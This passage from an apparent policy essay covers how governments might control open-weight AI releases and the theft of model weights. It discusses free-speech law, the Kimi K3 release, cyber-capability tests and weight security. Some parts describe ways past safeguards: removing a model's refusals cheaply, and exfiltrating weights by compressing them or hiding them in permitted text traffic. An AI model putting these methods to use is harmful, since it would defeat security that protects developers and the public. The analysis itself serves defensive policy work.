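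Rozenshtein was responding to a group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, which had warned the government that export controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment. He argues that the more sharing code resembles ordinary communication between people, the stronger the code's claim to be speech. Source code can have a strong claim, because anyone who knows a little Python can follow a short program. He thinks weights have a much weaker one, because even an expert has to run the model or analyze it with other software to learn anything from them. He grants that weights resemble scientific data, which may be protected, but says people mainly use them to make a computer do something.

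He denies a general right to publish weights but allows for exceptions. If a restriction on weights stopped people from using a model at all, it might violate the users' rights, just as a ban on a video game would. In 2024 he thought this would rarely matter, because most people used models through hosted services. It matters more for a hospital or law firm that can't send its records to another company. He also accepts that someone might publish weights as a protest against AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny.

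The strongest reply came three months later from Michel Paradis, who argued in Lawfare that large language models are themselves pure speech, so courts should apply strict scrutiny to laws about them. He started from *Moody*, in which the Supreme Court extended protections developed for newspapers and parades to companies that curate vast amounts of other people's speech. On this view, it hardly matters that nobody can read the weights, because they come from human writing that people selected and the model they produce works in language.

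Paradis has the better argument when a law targets a model's statements about politics or history, but Rozenshtein does when it targets a model's actions, such as breaking into a computer. A law against publishing models with strong hacking skills would be much like the DVD law in *Corley*, since running the code causes the harm without anyone needing to read anything.

Biological weapons are a harder case for the government because the model would give instructions that a person would have to understand and follow, which is closer to *The Progressive*'s article. Speech law may therefore leave officials more freedom to restrict hacking models than models that teach biology, although a pandemic could do more damage than a cyberattack. The government could still win a case about biological weapons. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a demanding test and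 still upheld a law that stopped Americans from giving expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even advice on peaceful methods.

### Safeguards for a licensing system

Vagle considers it unclear whether weights are speech and argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless. This is sensible, because the whole system would otherwise depend on how courts answer that question. If a court struck down the licensing law after several years, officials might lose their power over releases just when a dangerous model was ready.

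The obvious model for such protections is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to get a board of censors to approve every film before showing it. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without submitting it, and the state admitted that the board would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the procedure put too much of the burden on the exhibitor, who might have to wait months for a court to overrule the censors. The table gives the Court's three requirements and one way to adapt each to weights.

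| Requirement in *Freedman* | Possible version for weights |
|---|---|
| The censor must prove that the film is unprotected | The agency must show, with test results, that the release would give serious help with a harm named in the law |
| Within a short, fixed period, the censor must approve the film or go to court to stop it | The agency has a set number of days to test the model, and the developer may publish if the agency does nothing |
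| A judge must reach a final decision promptly | A court hears the case on a fast schedule, with security-cleared lawyers for any classified evidence |

The June order on Fable met none of these requirements and left Anthropic little chance of a quick appeal. *Freedman* may not have applied because the order concerned hosted access, but a similar letter about an open-weight release would have the same defects. The licensing framework that Conner describes has a more basic defect, because developers can't follow standards that the government hasn't published.

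*Freedman*'s time limit fits weights less well than films. A censor can watch a film in two hours, but testers may need weeks to find out what a model can do after fine-tuning. A rule that lets the developer publish if the agency misses its deadline could also allow the irreversible release of a dangerous model because the agency was short of staff. Congress could reduce this risk by starting the review period before the weights are published, when the developer first offers the model as a hosted service and can still withdraw it.

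The government might not need to meet the full *Freedman* standard. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city could require permits for large gatherings in parks without the *Freedman* procedures, because the permits did not depend on what people said there. Officials would argue that a license based on hacking tests doesn't depend on any message either. But even park permits need clear standards and a way to challenge decisions in court, so a licensing law for weights should have at least those.

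### Which controls would probably survive

A duty to keep weights secure, like the one in Illinois, is the control safest from a free-speech challenge, because it stops thieves and careless employees but leaves the developer free to publish. The government can also punish theft. A website that posts stolen weights without having helped steal them has a slightly better defense than the thief, because in *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call that someone else had supplied. But the Third Circuit stressed that the recording was passed on to let people hear what the speakers had said, and weights contain no such conversation.

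A narrow license with prompt court review would probably survive a First Amendment challenge as well. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat it as an "administrative prior restraint", which is easier to justify than a ban on particular research. The joint Lawfare essay reached a similar conclusion about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to rule out certain catastrophic abilities or take precautions against them. The essay accepted that this might keep some models from being released, but warned that courts could rule against a regulator who refused to read developers' safety evidence or deliberately set a standard that nobody could meet. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, argue that weights should not get First Amendment protection at all, which would make such rules easier to defend.

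Laws that require developers to disclose information are somewhat vulnerable to free-speech challenges. California requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block the law. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it. According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he treated the disclosures as related to commercial speech, which gets less protection, because customers can use them to choose a model. But Lawfare reports that he also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, and the company has appealed. A duty to report test results privately to a regulator would reveal less to competitors, but a company could still object that the government was forcing it to speak.

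A ban on all open-weight models above some amount of training compute is more doubtful. Compute is a poor measure of danger, so if weights are speech, a judge could reasonably ask why the government didn't test the models instead. A license requirement for papers about training methods would be harder to defend, because it would restrict ordinary scientific writing. Rules about a model's opinions would be harder still to defend. Frazier (2026) warns in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that the First Amendment is an obstacle to regulating the contents of the documents in which companies set out their models' values.

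The First Amendment doesn't protect what the Chinese company Moonshot does in Beijing, but Americans have a right to receive material from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to request foreign communist propaganda in writing before the post office would deliver it. An American who wanted to download Moonshot's Kimi K3 could cite that case against a ban. The government could reply with the Court's 2025 TikTok decision, which upheld a law banning the app in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. But the justices accepted the government's concern about data collection, which doesn't apply to a model run offline because it sends no data to China.

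A control that satisfies the First Amendment also needs a legal basis. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Mark and Scher think Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could license releases, because the Court expects clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. They also worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI. Congress could help by writing the standards and deadlines into the law.

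## Which framing fits open-weight release?

No single framing fits every stage of an open-weight release. A license requirement, as in export control, can block a release before it happens, but only a government with power over the developer can enforce it. Product law gives regulators a named company to deal with once a model reaches their market. Publication norms can cross borders, but nobody can make a developer follow them. After copies have spread, no framing offers much control over the model itself. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 is a good test case because governments knew about it in advance and only China's could realistically have stopped it.

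### Eleven days' notice

Moonshot AI unveiled K3 on July 16 and began offering it as a hosted service. According to Fortune (2026), it was by far the largest open-weight model, with far more parameters than DeepSeek V4, which has 1.6 trillion. Moonshot's download page showed a countdown to the release of the weights on July 27.

In the meantime, two government testing bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the hosted version of Kimi K3. They published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23. One test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and measured how far K3 got toward a working attack. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open-weight model at hacking. K3 never ran code of its choice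 on the target, which is the most serious result, while the best models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

In the simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached only step 11. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed the whole attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way in. But their network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so many real targets would be harder to attack.

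Moonshot published the weights on schedule four days later, along with a technical report (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Willison noted that seven providers were already offering K3 that day through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and that most charged Moonshot's own price. A regulator who wanted to withdraw K3 on July 28 would have had to deal with Moonshot, the download site, those providers and an unknown number of people with private copies.

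### The gap between open and closed models

Britain's AISI measures how far open models trail closed ones by counting the months between the release of an open model and that of a closed model that performs about as well. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the leading open model was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in February. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a gap of nearly seven months. AISI had found a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

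The institute considers the longer figure weaker evidence because it comes from only a few simulated networks. The institute also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. An earlier AISI report used outside data and put the gap in general ability at four to eight months. Moonshot's own comparison for K3.1 Pro in October implies a gap of at least three months.

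Open models have caught up somewhat, at least in hacking. This was not obvious in advance. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, pointed out that rising costs and growing secrecy might make open models fall further behind.

AISI treats the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a similar model. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen. If the gap of four to seven months had held for them, equally capable open models would have appeared between August and November. The institute warns that its results are not a forecast, and K3 was still well short of that level in July.

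The lag in months also leaves out cost. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at list prices and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about 45 times as many attempts with the open model. Defenders pay the lower price too, but an attacker needs only one of those attempts to succeed.

### The case for open weights

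On July 24, three days before Moonshot published K3, a large group of companies including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They conceded that a developer cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but opposed a prohibition.

The signatories first argue that open weights let a small company or a university build on an advanced model without training one or paying the highest prices for every routine task. The AISI prices support this. They also argue that outside researchers can examine open models, find weaknesses and develop safeguards. AISI, which has no model to sell, agrees in part, since some of its own safety research requires the weights. But scrutiny helps less than it does with ordinary open-source software, because findings about K3 can improve only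 the next model.

The third argument, independence from suppliers, became much stronger in June, when Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 overnight. Lawfare reports that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that companies could run it on their own hardware. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese developer, promoted its new model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls." Three providers handle about 88% of the AI traffic that US businesses send through APIs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author works for Reflection, an AI company that signed the July letter.

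Free weights can create dependence too. Another Lawfare essay compares them to the subsidized equipment that Chinese companies used to enter foreign telephone networks. Ethiopia needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power over its network. The comparison is only partly convincing for K3, because several companies can host the same weights and customers can switch hosts. But customers still depend on Moonshot for the next version, and a model that nobody updates loses much of its value within a year or so.

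Many supporters also see open weights as part of a contest between countries. Brookings published an argument that policies impeding American open-weight developers would be the single greatest threat to the US lead in AI. Hedlin wants the US government to make safer open-weight models a national priority, so that the rest of the world does not have to build on Chinese ones.

Most participants in this debate have something to gain. Cloud and chip companies earn money when customers run free models on rented machines. OpenAI signed the letter, although it publicly advocated licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Anthropic, which did not sign, sells only closed models.

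### The case for restricting them

The case for restriction uses the same reasoning the Fifth Circuit applied to gun files. A regulator can reverse a mistaken delay but not a mistaken release. This justifies some caution even if most releases are harmless, but not indefinite delay, since users lose something every month and a delay that officials keep renewing amounts to a ban.

Dario Amodei answered the letter for Anthropic on July 27. He agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he disputed the assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while making and distributing a vaccine would take years. Defenders may fare better against hacking, because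 a software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days.

Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, but he did not ask for a ban either. The signatories prefer protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms." Their standard works for a hosted model, because the developer can respond after the first serious case. With open weights, a government that waits for demonstrated harm will act when it can no longer recall the weights. Testing before release is therefore the better rule for open weights, as long as it covers only the few models capable enough to be dangerous.

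### Marginal risk

Critics of restrictions often argue that a dangerous-sounding release adds little to what people can already do. This is a claim about marginal risk, which is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it. The expected harm without the release is harder to estimate because it depends on which other models and tools people would use instead.

The idea of comparing open weights with existing alternatives entered US policy in 2024. President Biden had ordered the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for public comments that February. Its July report compared open weights with closed models and with existing technology such as search engines. Without such a comparison, officials might restrict a model for providing information that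 is already in university libraries. The report advised against immediate restrictions and set out a plan for collecting evidence and checking it against agreed warning signs.

For K3, the answer depends on the baseline. Compared with GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download, K3 got six steps further in the simulated network attack and scored eight points higher on the browser flaws. Compared with the best closed models, it added no raw ability. That second comparison makes the release look safer than it was, because the testers had switched off the safeguards on those American models. A criminal would need a jailbreak to get past those safeguards and would also have to avoid the provider's monitoring. K3's safeguards did not stop the testers even when switched on.

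When developers discuss risks, they tend to subtract what existing models already offer, but they don't do this for benefits. A fair calculation would use the same baseline for both. If a small company could already do most of its work with GLM-5.2, the benefit of releasing K3 was only its improvement over GLM-5.2.

To keep small increases from adding up unnoticed, regulators could compare every release with the best open model as of a fixed date, say January 2026, rather than with the latest one. They could also set an absolute limit, such as completing a realistic network attack in most attempts, that would apply regardless of what others had released. Choosing the limit would be difficult, and Moonshot would have little reason to respect one that applied only to American companies.

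### Before the upload

The table shows what each framing could have required for K3 at each stage, assuming that the necessary rules had been in force.

| Framing | Before the upload | At release | After copies have spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product security | Moonshot tests the model and reduces its risks; Brussels could require this for the EU market | Moonshot declares that the model conforms; Brussels could fine it or order it off the EU market | Moonshot warns users and offers a new version; hosting companies can install it for their customers |
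| Export control | Moonshot applies for a license; Beijing could refuse it | US rules stop applying, because the weights are now published | Washington can restrict chips, which may delay the next model |
| Publication norms | Moonshot gets an outside review and delays or filters the model; no government enforces this | Hugging Face could refuse to accept the file | Hugging Face could delete its copy |

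Under every framing, the best time to act was before the upload, because Moonshot was easy to identify and still controlled the weights. A delay would have affected legitimate users relatively little. Most could have used the hosted service, although those who needed to keep their data in-house or study the weights could not. It is difficult to say which government could have made Moonshot wait.

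Beijing could have restricted K3's release, because Moonshot is based in China. Chinese officials were already considering limits. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about curbing foreign access to their best models. The options included barring public release. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expected China to let companies publish basic models freely, require a security review for the most advanced ones and keep the most sensitive ones inside the country. K3 would probably have needed a review under that system.

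China's October draft is milder than that because it gives open releases automatic licenses. But CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights* still describes a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights, and considers what it would mean for other countries' independence. If China stopped publishing its best models, Rio's city government could keep its existing copy of Qwen but might have no free successor. A country that adopted open weights to avoid depending on Washington would then have been relying on Beijing for new models.

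Chinese officials also have good reasons to keep allowing open-weight releases. Cheung and Wang describe open weights as partly a response to China's shortage of computing power. Leading Chinese AI founders estimate that this shortage leaves China about two years behind the United States. Published models also give Chinese chipmakers something to design for. And a Chinese security review would protect China's interests, so officials might approve a model that endangered American hospitals, or block one that was harmless but commercially valuable.

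Washington had much less power over K3. Cheung and Wang write that Beijing takes advantage of the US having no legal tool for regulating published weights. Commerce could have threatened to cut Moonshot off from American chips, but no US license rule applied to the upload. Washington had more influence over Hugging Face, an American company. But an order to refuse the file would have raised free-speech objections, and Moonshot could have used Alibaba's ModelScope instead.

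US officials have more power over American developers, and Congress may expand it. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026 (press release, Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime, under which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Two competing proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3 unless it passes first, so Schiff will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

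An approval duty does well on most of the five criteria. It makes the developer responsible, applies while the developer still has control, and lets the government withhold approval before any copies spread. But it would not have stopped an upload in Beijing. If American developers had to wait for approval while Chinese ones did not, American users might download more Chinese models. That is a reason to limit the duty to models that would add something dangerous to what is already public, and to decide on approvals quickly, but not to drop the duty, since American companies have the most capable models and so could do the most damage by publishing them.

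Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. One large difference may be that the administration's 2026 review reportedly excludes American open-weight models, though outsiders can't confirm this because the framework is unpublished. Such an exclusion would help American developers compete with Moonshot, but the government would then review models that their developers can still withdraw and skip those that nobody can withdraw. A company impatient with the review could avoid it by publishing its weights. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes a similar problem with the 2025 export rule, which gave countries outside the allied group an incentive to turn to open models.

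A White House group called the SI Force has told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. If the order covers open-weight developers, auditors could examine their models before release, but the developers would still decide whether to publish the weights.

Publication norms would have required more of Moonshot than it did. *Beyond the Binary* proposes that developers use a rigorous risk assessment to choose how openly to release a model, with several options between fully closed and fully open. Moonshot could have kept K3 on its own servers until it had studied the British and American results. It could also have removed hacking material from the training data, as it later did for K3.1 Pro. Neither step needed a law, but a competitor might have published first. For this reason, Amodei thinks mandatory testing would have to be global. He considers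 limited cooperation with China possible on biological weapons, which threaten both countries.

### The AI Act's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act was the most relevant law already in force. It applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, so uploading K3 for Europeans to download probably brought Moonshot within its scope. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, it also covers harm that a model's users could do to other people.

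Providers of general-purpose models normally have four main duties: to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright compliance policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of open-source models must still have a copyright policy and publish the training-data summary, but they don't have to keep the documentation, inform other companies or appoint a representative. Exempting them from these duties makes sense because anyone can inspect the model directly.

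To qualify, the developer must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use, under a license that lets people use, change and share it freely. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licenses that require a separate commercial agreement for particular uses. K3's license requires one for large hosting businesses, so K3 probably doesn't qualify. The label makes no legal difference, though Willison credits Moonshot with consistently calling K3 "open weight," while the press release quoted by Fortune used "open-source."

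The more important limit is that models with "systemic risk," roughly those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU, get no exemption, even under the most permissive license. Their providers must notify the Commission, test for dangerous behavior, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the abandoned American export entry. The Commission can also designate models trained with fewer operations.

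K3 very likely crosses that line, though outsiders can't calculate its compute because Moonshot has not disclosed how much data it was trained on. If it was trained on 30 trillion tokens, then by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, it would pass 10^25 operations by using just 2% of its 2.8 trillion parameters, or 56 billion, on each token. The Commission could then have asked Moonshot for the kind of testing that AISI and CAISI did, and for evidence that it had reduced the risks they found. It is less clear how a developer can reduce the risk of a model whose safeguards anyone can remove. Filtering the training data or postponing the release may be the only convincing answers.

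These duties had applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, six days after Moonshot's upload. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, order its withdrawal from the EU market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Moonshot could ignore a fine if it had no assets in Europe. But its European customers and the platforms that host its models would have trouble ignoring an order, so the Commission has real influence only over companies that want European business.

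The AI Act handles modified copies less well. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. This spares thousands of small companies that fine-tune models for their own purposes. But a person who removes a model's refusals with $200 of computing uses far less than a third of Moonshot's training compute, and so takes on none of the provider's duties.

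### After copies have spread

By late July, US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The essay *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell, and Sharma, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect countries' control over their own technology.

The answers depend on whom the ban covers. A ban on hosting K3 is feasible because there are few large hosts, and they can be identified and fined. It would stop casual users, who don't own suitable hardware. A ban on business use would be harder to enforce. Large companies would mostly comply, but a supplier could fine-tune K3, rename it and sell it inside another product, perhaps without telling customers. A ban on possession would require the government to search private computers for files that look like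 any other data. The full K3 is large enough to be conspicuous, but the smallest open-weight models fit on a personal device.

All three versions would affect honest users most. Amodei makes this point about a ban on business use, arguing that people planning cyberattacks or biological attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American companies. Businesses would lose a cheap model that their foreign competitors could still use, and attackers abroad would keep their copies. A ban at this stage would therefore do little to prevent misuse and would considerably harm honest users.

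A narrower ban makes more sense if officials worry that a foreign developer has hidden a backdoor in its weights. They could forbid power companies and hospitals to use the model, much as some governments have excluded suppliers from their telephone networks. These organizations would have a reason to comply because they would be the potential victims. Such a ban is ordinary product regulation, and it would be justified only if there were some evidence of a backdoor or no practical way to check for one.

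Khawam argues that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The K3 file is no longer a chokepoint, so regulators would have to find other things people need to use it or build its successor. Chips are the obvious candidate, but the November rule covers only data centers that supply the computing power of hundreds of chips, and someone who wants to misuse K3 can rent a single machine.

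Cloud companies could check the identity of customers who rent such machines, but could not easily tell what a customer was running without monitoring private work. Hosted closed models are another point of control, because Chinese developers can use their answers for distillation. Amodei believes that industrial-scale distillation has brought China's best models to within a few months of America's. American companies can look for suspicious accounts and close them, which might lengthen the gap before the next open release. The July letter's signatories warn against broad rules on distillation, since developers also use it legitimately to improve their own models.

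Regulating hosts is more useful for reducing ordinary misuse. A law could require every large commercial host of a highly capable model to filter requests and close abusive accounts, whoever trained the model. People who run the model on their own hardware would avoid the filters, but many less skilled users would not.

Governments can also use the months before an open model catches up with the best closed ones to strengthen cyber defenses. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organizations to improve their basic security and use AI for defense. That would work better if developers gave early access to their best closed models to hospitals and small software projects as well as the largest companies.

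## Which framing fits the theft of weights?

None of the three framings fits theft well. Product-security law protects a product's users, export control covers transfers abroad, and publication norms only work on people who want to follow them. A custody duty would fit better. It requires whoever holds something dangerous to guard it, track it and report its loss. American law already imposes one on laboratories that keep anthrax, and the European Union and three US states have enacted parts of such a duty for model weights. But California's version requires a developer to report a theft only if someone is killed or injured as a result.

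### Attackers and security levels

The usual yardstick for weight security comes from RAND, an American research institute. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 ways to attack a developer, from bribing an employee to tampering with hardware before delivery. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, then set out five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the strongest class it would probably stop.

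| Level | Attacker it should probably stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading intelligence service | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
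| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The first steps up the scale are ordinary good practice. The developer keeps fewer copies of the weights in fewer places, lets fewer people read them, and watches its own staff for unusual behavior. The highest levels call for isolated networks and specially secured hardware. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national-security agencies.

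Much of the burden of securing weights is lost time. A researcher who can copy a model to her own machine works faster than one who has to book a session in a locked facility. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker said some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops but expected developers to move them into data centers. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, first published in May 2026, aims for requirements that preserve productivity and anticipates further updates to them.

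The leading developers are probably at about SL3, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter, which would mean they can disrupt criminals and insiders but not a determined state. This is an outsider's estimate, and developers have good reasons not to publish the details that would confirm it. They do publish safety policies, and securing weights is a common theme in the twelve that METR, a non-profit AI evaluator, compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But a company can rewrite its own policy, and some commit to little. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework matched RAND's levels to its models' abilities, but only as recommendations.

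*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay on a blog that tracks AI developers' safety practices, argued that SL3 suited the models of its time. The risk it addressed was that criminals might steal and publish weights. It added that real assurance would take SL5, but that even a careful company shouldn't adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful rivals would then overtake it. The worry about rivals is reasonable and is the best argument for a legal duty, which would slow every developer it covers by a similar amount.

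The levels also need recalibrating. RAND measured attackers in people and dollars when AI agents could do little hacking. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* argues for a national effort to reach the top level and warns that AI will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. Three people with a good model may soon do what used to take ten professionals, so a developer that met SL3 in 2024 and changed nothing may no longer meet it.

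### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Weight files are very large, which helps their owner by slowing theft. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. Over a connection of one gigabit (10^9 bits) per second, copying the file takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, so a thief could finish in one evening after the security team has gone home.

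If the data center lets out no more than 10 gigabytes a day, the same file takes 100 days to copy, which gives the developer more time to notice the theft. The delay also makes the stolen weights less valuable. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. If that is right, a thief who began copying on the day of a model's release would have used up about half to four-fifths of that lead by the time the copy was complete. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its weights.

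The cap offers less protection than the arithmetic suggests. A thief inside the system could first compress the weights to half a byte each, as Moonshot does for Kimi K3, and finish in 50 days. The compressed copy might perform slightly worse, but not by enough to deter most thieves. If two data centers hold the same model and the thief has broken into both, the time halves again.

A more serious difficulty is that a hosted model has to send text to its customers. Ten gigabytes divided among a million users gives each about 10 kilobytes, or some 1,700 words. A service with hundreds of millions of users needs a much higher cap, and a patient thief could try to hide pieces of the weights in the permitted traffic. The operator would therefore have to separate the route that carries answers from every other route, cap each one, and check that what leaves as text really is text. Network limits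 also can't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive.

### Three breaches in 2026

Three incidents in 2026 tested developers' security in different ways. As far as anyone has reported, none of them exposed weights.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorized group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. The group used a contractor's access. It could apparently use the model much as a customer would, and Anthropic could end that use by closing an account.

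In October, a startup called Cathedral used AI agents to test Anthropic's systems under Anthropic's program for outside security testers. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got into sales, personnel and IT systems through other companies' software, and reached salary details and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said the agents never reached source code or model weights. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day.

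凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), an account on a Chinese news site, includes Anthropic's statement that Cathedral spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success before the twelve-hour breach it claims. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the *Washington Post*. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem that every company with outside software suppliers shares, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

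The case is only weak evidence that Anthropic keeps its weights well apart from its office systems, because Cathedral was a tester that stopped and reported what it had found. A spy who could read internal messages would have stayed quiet and used them to learn who works with the weights and where the weights are stored.

In the third incident, OpenAI found a recording device on September 30, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. The device was built on a circuit board that sells for $13.99, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). On October 9 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, who is charged with intercepting conversations and faces up to five years in prison. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) quotes the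 company as having "no indications" that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data.

Model weights are easier to secure than the know-how for training better models. Weights can be locked up as a single file, whereas know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads. A thief may need only a short conversation or a glance at a screen to steal it, and a hidden microphone that couldn't capture a terabyte of weights can record someone explaining a training method. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal such know-how. A rival with enough chips might prefer it to the weights, since it helps with every later model.

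### Trade-secret law and the Ding case

American law already makes stealing weights a crime. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. A closed model's weights almost certainly qualify. The owner can also sue in federal court, and separate laws punish breaking into computers. The requirement of reasonable measures gives developers a mild incentive to protect their weights, because a careless developer might lose its claim.

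The act defines two main crimes. Theft of trade secrets means taking them for someone else's economic benefit, knowing that this will injure the owner. Economic espionage is the more serious crime, and prosecutors must also prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents.

Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, joined the company in 2019 and began taking files three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. He took thousands of pages about the chips and software that Google's data centers use to train large models. According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted material into a notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. That method works for documents, but nobody could have moved a large model's weights that way.

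In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven espionage counts and seven trade-secret counts. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but upheld the trade-secret counts.

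Each of those counts carries up to ten years in prison. On September 1 Ding received a prison sentence of a year minus a day, plus two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports differ on the fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts it at $2,500, while Business Today (2026) puts it at $25,000. Ding is appealing the conviction.

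A prosecution like this takes years, can't retrieve the copied weights, and requires that the authorities can arrest the thief. Agents arrested Ding in California, but an intelligence officer who copies weights from abroad will probably never be tried in an American court, even if identified.

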